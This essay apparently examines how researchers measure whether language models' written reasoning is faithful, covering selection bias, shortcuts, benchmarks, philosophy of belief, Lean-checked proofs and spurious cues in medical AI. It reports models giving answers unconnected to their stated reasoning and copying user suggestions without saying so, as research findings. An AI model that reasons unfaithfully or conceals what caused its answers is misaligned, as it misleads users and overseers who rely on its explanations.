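Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right and complies with the edit on 48 of them, and it gets 40 wrong and complies on 20 of them. The correct-only score is 48/60 = 0.80, the all-case score is 68/100 = 0.68, and the gap is 0.12. The formula gives the same gap, since the covariance is 0.48 − 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.072, and 0.072/0.60 = 0.12.

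The gap also equals the share of wrong answers multiplied by the difference in compliance between right and wrong answers, here 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.50). It is zero if the model is always right or if compliance is the same for right and wrong answers.

When the gap is positive, keeping only right answers makes a model look more faithful. This doesn't conflict with Bentham and colleagues' finding that accurate models look less faithful. They compared different models on whether their answers stay the same without written reasoning, while Pan and Pan compare two ways of scoring one model on whether it follows an edit.

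### Difficulty and shortcuts

Pan and Pan describe two ways in which compliance and correctness can become linked, one of which is problem difficulty. On harder problems, a model is more likely to give a wrong answer and to make a mistake when it works through the edited version. Keeping only correct answers therefore selects for easier problems, where compliance is higher.

Looking only at right answers can also distort measures of faithfulness when a model can take shortcuts. Suppose a prompt contains a suggested answer, and a model can reach the right answer either by following its written steps or by copying the suggestion. Even if the two routes are unrelated across all questions, they can become related among the right answers, because a right answer reached without one route probably came by the other. Statisticians call this collider bias.

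Shortcuts can distort the score in either direction. The correct answers will include too many cases where the model followed its written steps if doing so is more reliable than copying, and too few if copying is more reliable. Pan and Pan calculated a hypothetical example in which written reasoning almost never succeeds without help from a shortcut. One model relied on its reasoning 45% of the time and another 70%, but their scores on correct answers alone were 0.504 and 0.308, so excluding wrong answers reversed their order.

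### What Pan and Pan measured

Pan and Pan tested models on arithmetic problems in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. They gave each model the original problem and, separately, a version with one step replaced by a fixed value, such as "S3 = 12 (given)". A program calculated the right answer to both. The table shows the four deployments (models as served by a particular provider) that made some mistakes on the original problems.

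| Deployment | Problems | Accuracy | All-case score | Correct-only score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 |

All four gaps are positive, but the top two are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.3 has the most precise estimate, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 10.4 points. It complied on 58.1% of the problems it had got right and 42.9% of those it had got wrong.

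To estimate how much of the gap difficulty explains, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by how many operations they could have edited. Differences between these groups accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, with an interval from about 27% to 69%. This association doesn't show that difficulty caused that share. When they grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the right answer, the figure fell to 26.6%, so both estimates leave most of the gap unexplained. The number of operations is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, since GLM-5.3 complied more often on problems with 11 operations than on those with 3 to 8.

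The researchers found no sign of shortcuts in the main experiments, where the prompts included suggested answers, but their method couldn't detect a model silently copying a correct suggestion. In a small separate test, they told models to rely on a "definitive" value that was wrong. A deployment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave that value in all 12 cases. In one, it worked out the right value in its written reasoning and then gave the wrong one as its final answer, so that reasoning was plainly unfaithful. Keeping only correct answers would have excluded all 12 cases.

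A more serious limitation of the main experiment is that Pan and Pan posed the edited problem afresh instead of editing reasoning that the model had written. *A* is therefore 1 exactly when the model gets the edited problem right, and the link between *A* and *C* may largely show that a model that can solve one arithmetic problem can often solve a similar one. The algebra still holds, but the 7.4-point gap is weak evidence of how large the gap would be in tests that edit a model's own reasoning. Compliance didn't depend only on arithmetic skill, though. Another model, Qwen3.8-Max, got all 20 of its original problems right but only 12 of the edited ones, perhaps because it sometimes recalculated the step it had been given.

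### Which cases researchers leave out

Pan and Pan also checked which cases were included in 18 papers on faithfulness and related topics. Only a few of the analyses were limited to right answers. One was Arcuschin and colleagues' search for illogical steps in Putnam solutions, though their comparison of reversed questions included both right and wrong answers. Bogdan and colleagues studied which reasoning steps matter, using only right answers for a general knowledge test but a balance of right and wrong answers for mathematics. Pan and Pan chose the papers to compare methods, so their review can't show how common it is to exclude wrong answers.

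Many of the other papers selected cases differently. Chen and colleagues, for example, kept questions on which a hint had changed the answer. Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which the direct and the reasoned answer agreed, so that the improvement from reasoning wouldn't affect their measure of faithfulness. Pan and Pan's formula applies to any such rule if *C* records whether a case was kept.

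Scoring faithfulness on a selected set of answers is legitimate, and Arcuschin and colleagues had a good reason to exclude wrong answers. But it would be a mistake to report the result as though it described all of a model's reasoning.

### Whether compliance is itself a mark for correctness

Even if researchers include every case, Pan and Pan's *A* still depends on the right answer to the edited problem, so using it may look like appraising the model's reasoning.

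Suppose a problem asks a model to add 36 and 59 and then add 18. The model adds column by column but never carries, so it writes 85 and then 93. Researchers replace the 85 with 47 and expect the answer 65, which is what someone who accepts the 47 and adds correctly will say. They aren't claiming that 47 is the sum of 36 and 59, or that 65 answers the original question.

But this model doesn't add correctly. Its rule gives 55 for 47 + 18, so it answers 55. Its answer depends on the written step exactly as its method requires, yet *A* is 0. The expected answer assumes a model that calculates correctly, so for a model that doesn't, *A* partly measures arithmetic accuracy.

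In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) used tasks in which a fixed rule turns a model's written steps into a decision. In one, the model fills in a checklist for a student's chemistry answer and adds up the marks. They checked whether the total matched the model's own checklist, whether or not that checklist was correct, then edited the checklist and checked again. On three of the four sets of tasks, the share of cases that passed both checks was on average about 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share that passed the first check.

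When the models could pass the checklist to a tool that did the adding, the difference fell below 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty with the calculation. That is plausible for the checklists, but the tool also made the edit harder to ignore, since the model only had to copy the edited steps into its request. On programming tasks, however, they think the stronger models had been bypassing the written steps and working out the answer from the code.

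They also found that models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This could be another selection effect. They introduced errors only where the model's steps had been right and corrections only where the steps had been wrong, so the corrections probably fell on harder cases.

Researchers could make *A* a better prediction by prompting the model for 47 + 18 in a separate conversation. If the output is 55, they should expect 55 after the edit. This requires no answer key, though a model may calculate differently when given the sum on its own.

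### Designs that reduce the influence of accuracy

Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case whenever researchers can calculate what should follow from an edit. This removes the selection effect but not the influence of ability on *A*. It also adds cases that are harder to interpret. The four deployments complied on 38% to 51% of the problems they had originally got wrong, and some of those answers may have matched the prediction by coincidence. Outside arithmetic and logic, an edit seldom has a single consequence that researchers can calculate.

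Another approach is to ask multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* to test whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as the text it is working from grows. One could ask a model to pick a multiple of 3 from 12, 15, 18 and 21, then check whether its later statements fit its choice. They found that larger models were not more consistent, but that further training on code and mathematics made models more consistent. The same training led to more logical failures, so the test seems to measure something other than general skill at reasoning.

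Because every choice is right, accuracy on the question can't affect the result, but the model's ability still might. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023), an earlier test that also used tasks with several correct answers, found that more capable models were more consistent. It also found that models often gave substantial probability to correct answers they hadn't chosen, so a consistent choice doesn't necessarily mean the model had ruled out the others. Nor does consistency show faithfulness, since a model could stick to 18 throughout a conversation while giving a reason that had nothing to do with why it chose 18.

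The most direct way to check a measure of faithfulness is to test it on answers whose causes researchers already know. Zaman and Srivastava did this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) by editing the facts stored in a model. If a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it has stored that she is a singer, an explanation that mentions her singing is faithful, but one that mentions her album sales is not. They scored each metric by how often it rated the faithful explanation higher. Angdembay and colleagues report that prominent metrics often did no better than chance. The method relies on the edit working as intended, but an edit can change some answers without changing related ones, as it did in the model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

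Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva built a benchmark called Bona Fide in 2026 for the same purpose. Angdembay and colleagues report that metrics based on altering the reasoning scored below chance on it. As Pan and Pan describe the benchmark, its responses either give the correct answer outright or follow a wrong hint. If so, every answer caused by a hint is wrong and every other answer is right, so a metric could tell the two causes apart just by detecting wrong answers. Adding correct hints, and mistakes that models make without a hint, would break the link between hints and wrong answers.

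Known causes also have to resemble the causes that operate in ordinary use. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to choose an answer before writing their reasoning, which guaranteed that the reasoning came afterwards. Probes trained to recognise these responses did not work on responses that people had labelled unfaithful. Probes trained on responses where a hint had changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it did work on the labelled responses, but only for some models and some kinds of question.

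## When the cause of an answer bears on whether to trust it

Suppose a model answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59, and researchers trace the answer and find that the model repeated a number the user had suggested. The answer is still right, as anyone can check by adding the numbers, but someone who can't add them now has less reason to believe it. Philosophers argued about cases like this long before language models existed.

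### C. S. Lewis and Elizabeth Anscombe

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, thought that a complete causal explanation could discredit a belief. In *Miracles* (1947), he argued against naturalism, the view that nothing exists beyond nature. *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011) recounts his rule that no thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it. Lewis reasoned that if naturalism is true, such causes fully explain every thought, including the naturalist's belief in naturalism.

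The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to C. S. Lewis's argument against naturalism at Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1948. She saw no good reason to be a naturalist, according to *Distinguishing two theses in Anscombe's reply to C. S. Lewis* (2021), but she denied that anyone could refute naturalism in this way. One of her objections was that most natural causes are non-rational, not irrational. Wishful thinking is irrational, but a firing nerve cell is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. We should doubt a belief because of its cause only if we know that this cause tends to produce unreasonable beliefs. *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013) adds that we distrust the causes in Lewis's examples only because we have seen them lead people astray.

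She also warned that "because" is ambiguous. Someone who asks why you believe something may want to know what caused the belief or what supports it, and a full answer to one question may not answer the other. A belief is rational if the person holds it for good reasons, whatever else caused it. By the same argument, a complete list of the activations that produced a model's answer of 95 neither supports nor undermines that answer.

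C. S. Lewis conceded that "irrational" and "valid" were the wrong words, and for the 1960 edition of *Miracles* he replaced ten of the chapter's sixteen paragraphs with twenty-five new ones. *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013) explains that the new version starts from two senses of "because". "He cried out because it hurt" gives a cause, and "It must have hurt, because he cried out" gives a ground. Lewis now argued that a belief is rational only if its grounds help to cause it. LeaderU's *Lecture #3*, a set of notes on the argument, includes the premise that our inferences are not generally reasonable if rational grounds have no causal influence on them. According to an essay on the website Internet Infidels, Lewis thought naturalism failed this test because, if only physical causes are at work, they would produce the same conclusion even without the grounds.

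The premise about causal influence is right, and Anscombe had nearly granted it when she required the reasons to be the person's own. In 1981 she called the revision an improvement but thought nobody had yet answered a question he raised in it: "What is the connection between grounds and the actual occurrence of the belief?"

Experiments can partly test whether a model's answer depends on the grounds for it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the numbers that determine the right total also cause its answer, whereas in the cosine problem its written calculation followed the user's suggestion. Both processes are entirely physical, but the grounds made a difference only in the addition. A physical process therefore need not reach the same conclusion with or without the grounds.

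C. S. Lewis could reply that responding to numerals is not the same as seeing that a total follows from them. In the revised chapter, he concluded that neither natural selection nor experience could produce real insight. But to decide whether to rely on Haiku's sums, we need to know how often the process behind them gives the right total, not whether Haiku has insight.

### When it is a fallacy to appeal to origins

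The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its tail. Chemists accept the ring because of experimental evidence, even though a dream is a poor reason to believe in it. C. S. Lewis mocked a version of this fallacy, which he called Bulverism, in which people explain why their opponents hold a view without first showing that it is wrong.

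In other cases, the origin of a belief bears on whether to trust it, sometimes because the cause of the belief is also evidence for it. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) begins with someone who believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. His memory of the name both explains the belief and supports it.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a more general account, known as reliabilism, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He argued that a belief is justified if the process that produced it, such as careful observation, tends to produce true beliefs. Wishful thinking doesn't meet this standard. Goldman's account fits Anscombe's point about causes with a bad record, and it implies that a causal explanation can't affect trust by itself. Someone also has to know how often that kind of cause leads to right answers, which normally requires checking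 some answers. Researchers therefore need an answer key to find out how reliable a circuit is, though they can trace it without one.

Critics of reliabilism point out that any process belongs to many types, some more reliable than others. If a user who is an accountant gives a total and the model repeats it, the process could be classed as copying a user's guess or as copying a professional's calculation. If accountants are right 99% of the time and the model's own sums are right only 90% of the time, the model is more likely to be right if it copies the accountant. We therefore need to know whom a model copied before we can criticize it for copying.

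Reliabilism also explains why having good grounds isn't enough. A juror might hear conclusive evidence of a defendant's guilt but vote to convict because of the defendant's accent. The verdict is right, and the juror could defend it by citing the evidence. We still shouldn't want that juror at the next trial, because the same process would convict an innocent person with the same accent.

### Debunking arguments

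A debunking argument uses the origin of a belief to show that the person holding it isn't justified. A familiar example is "You're only an atheist because your parents were." The reasoning is usually that the upbringing would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. But learning about the upbringing might instead prompt someone to look at the arguments again. White doesn't count this as debunking, because any change of mind would then be due to the arguments.

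We can't test an arithmetic belief by asking whether someone would still hold it if it were false, because the true sum couldn't have been different. We can instead ask whether a model that answered 95 after the user suggested 95 would have answered 85 if the user had suggested 85. If so, the process that produced the answer is insensitive to the sum, even though 95 could not have been false.

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, considers how we discount what other people tell us when we think they are biased. A reader of a model's answer is in a similar position. If the model is biased towards agreeing with users, its agreement is weak evidence that a user is right, but no evidence that the user is wrong. A reader who rejected the answer as false because of the bias would commit the genetic fallacy.

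### A model that sometimes copies

Suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time when it computes them and 50% of the time when it copies a user's guess, and that it copies one answer in four. Someone who doesn't know which it did should expect the answer to be right with probability

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80

Learning that the model copied the user's guess lowers the probability that its answer is correct to 0.50, and learning that it computed the answer raises that probability to 0.90. Evidence of copying removes much of the support for the answer but doesn't show that it is false. It also means that the model's agreement adds nothing, because the model only repeated the user's guess.

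Now suppose that someone checks the answer with a test that passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the model copied and the answer passes, the probability that it is right is

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.02) = 0.98

| What we know about the answer | If the model computed it | If the model copied it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cause | 90% | 50% |
| It passed the test that lets through 2% of errors | 99.8% | 98.0% |
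| It passed a test that lets through no errors | 100% | 100% |

The cause changes the probability that the answer is right by 40 percentage points before any check, by less than 2 after a good check, and not at all after a perfect one. These figures assume that the check doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. If the checker is another model that also defers to the user's guess, it will pass the copied answer, right or wrong, and the probability will stay at 50%.

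Users often can't tell whether a model copied a suggested answer, because its written reasoning may not mention the suggestion, as experiments with hints have shown. Checking the answer itself is then more useful than any explanation the model gives.

### A proof that a machine can check

In mathematics, an independent check can be almost perfect. In November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing open since 2008. Turturean (2026) states in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* that instances of an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof while working in a research system he had built.

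The theorem concerns a polynomial *p* that takes a string of 0s and 1s and always gives a number between 0 and 1. The influence of an input is the average squared change in *p* when that input flips. If *d* is the polynomial's degree and Var(*p*) measures how much its value varies, then some input *i* satisfies

Inf*ᵢ*(*p*) ≥ (Var(*p*)/*d*)⁷

For the average of ten inputs, *d* is 1, the variance is 0.025 and each influence is 0.01, far above the bound. Polynomials like these describe how likely a quantum algorithm is to answer yes, so the theorem implies that an ordinary computer can approximate that probability on most inputs without reading exponentially more of the data. For yes-or-no questions, a quantum algorithm can therefore read exponentially less of the data only if the data has some special structure, such as a repeating pattern.

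The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts this version only if every step follows by fixed rules. The kernel needs no information about who or what wrote the proof. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), two independent implementations of Lean confirmed the four final theorems, with no gaps or added assumptions.

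Turturean includes a timeline of the discovery. The model proposed one of the main inequalities before the other principal results, but proved two of those results first. On the third day it completed a proof with an exponent of 22, where the formula above has 7, and later improved it. This history belongs to what Reichenbach called the context of discovery, and nobody needs it to check the proof. The timeline also records only the order of events. What happened inside the model to produce these ideas remains unexplained, but that doesn't make the theorem any less certain.

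An earlier attempt shows how much a mechanical check can add. In 2019 the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the same conjecture. Aaronson, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, reported that he had worked through it from start to finish, taking some standard facts on faith, and thought it was great. Another mathematician then found an apparently fatal flaw in one of its lemmas, and Keller and Klein withdrew the proof. By contrast, UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson considers the 2026 proof correct, though he does not fully understand it.

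A human reader still has to confirm, as Infobae notes, that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture Aaronson and Ambainis published. If someone had copied the conjecture wrongly, Lean's kernel would have certified a valid proof of a different statement. So the check shows that the proof is right without explaining what caused it, but only to someone who knows what the formal statement means.

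Experts also wanted to understand why the theorem is true, which is different from understanding why the model proved it. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), four researchers who received the finished proof reorganise it into four main steps and relate each to earlier mathematics. They accept weaker exponents to make the ideas clearer. Their account would be just as useful if a person had written the original proof. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) proves the conjecture in a different way, which gives a further reason to believe it.

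OpenAI separated the two kinds of information when it released a group of new mathematical results in August 2026. As quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, it provided a Lean certificate for each argument, along with a model's narration of its thinking. The proof would stand even if the narration were unfaithful, and the certificate is no evidence that the narration is accurate. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026), who had spent a couple of years on one of the problems as a graduate student, presumed the new proof was correct and pointed to its Lean version.

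For anyone who relies on Lean, the causes that still matter are those of the kernel's verdict. People trust that verdict because they know how the kernel works and can expect it to reject a step that doesn't follow. If a bug made the kernel accept everything, its approval would not be evidence that a proof is correct, even when the proof is.

### Right answers from irrelevant cues

Few decisions in medicine or hiring can be checked the way Lean checks a proof. A doctor may learn only weeks later whether a diagnosis was right, and an employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have done. People have to rely on a system's past record, and whether that record is a good guide to the next case depends on what produced the answers.

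*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) documents this problem in a network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where about 34% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the network scored the one with pneumonia higher 93.1% of the time (chance is 50%) on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 81.5% of the time on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

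Differences between the institutions are a likely explanation. Networks could identify where an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking patients by institution alone scored 0.861. A network could therefore learn to treat signs of Mount Sinai's equipment as signs of pneumonia. When the researchers widened the difference in pneumonia rates between the institutions, performance rose at those institutions but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the source as a cue, though other differences in patients or labelling may also have contributed to the drop.

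Suppose the network classifies a Mount Sinai patient as having pneumonia, mainly because of where the X-ray was taken, and a doctor then confirms the diagnosis. The cue no longer matters for that patient, but it matters a great deal to a hospital in Indiana that is thinking of buying the system because of its 0.931 score. Knowing what caused the right answers shows where the network's answers are likely to stop being right, which the score alone does not show.

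Language models can have similar weaknesses. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu et al., 2025) found that leading models, including GPT-5, often answered medical questions about an image correctly after the image was removed. This intervention shows that those answers could not have depended on the image. The models may have combined medical knowledge with clues in the wording, which is sometimes reasonable. But a correct answer to such a question is poor evidence that a model can read a scan, and the patients most likely to be harmed are those whose scans contradict the usual pattern. The models also changed some answers after trivial changes to the prompt.

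The cause of a hiring decision can matter even when it doesn't affect the decision's accuracy. Suppose a system rejects an applicant because of her sex, and a fair assessment would also have rejected her. Under American federal law, an employer can be liable if sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. Showing that another applicant was better does not answer her complaint, because the complaint is about why the employer rejected her. An account of what caused the decision could answer it.
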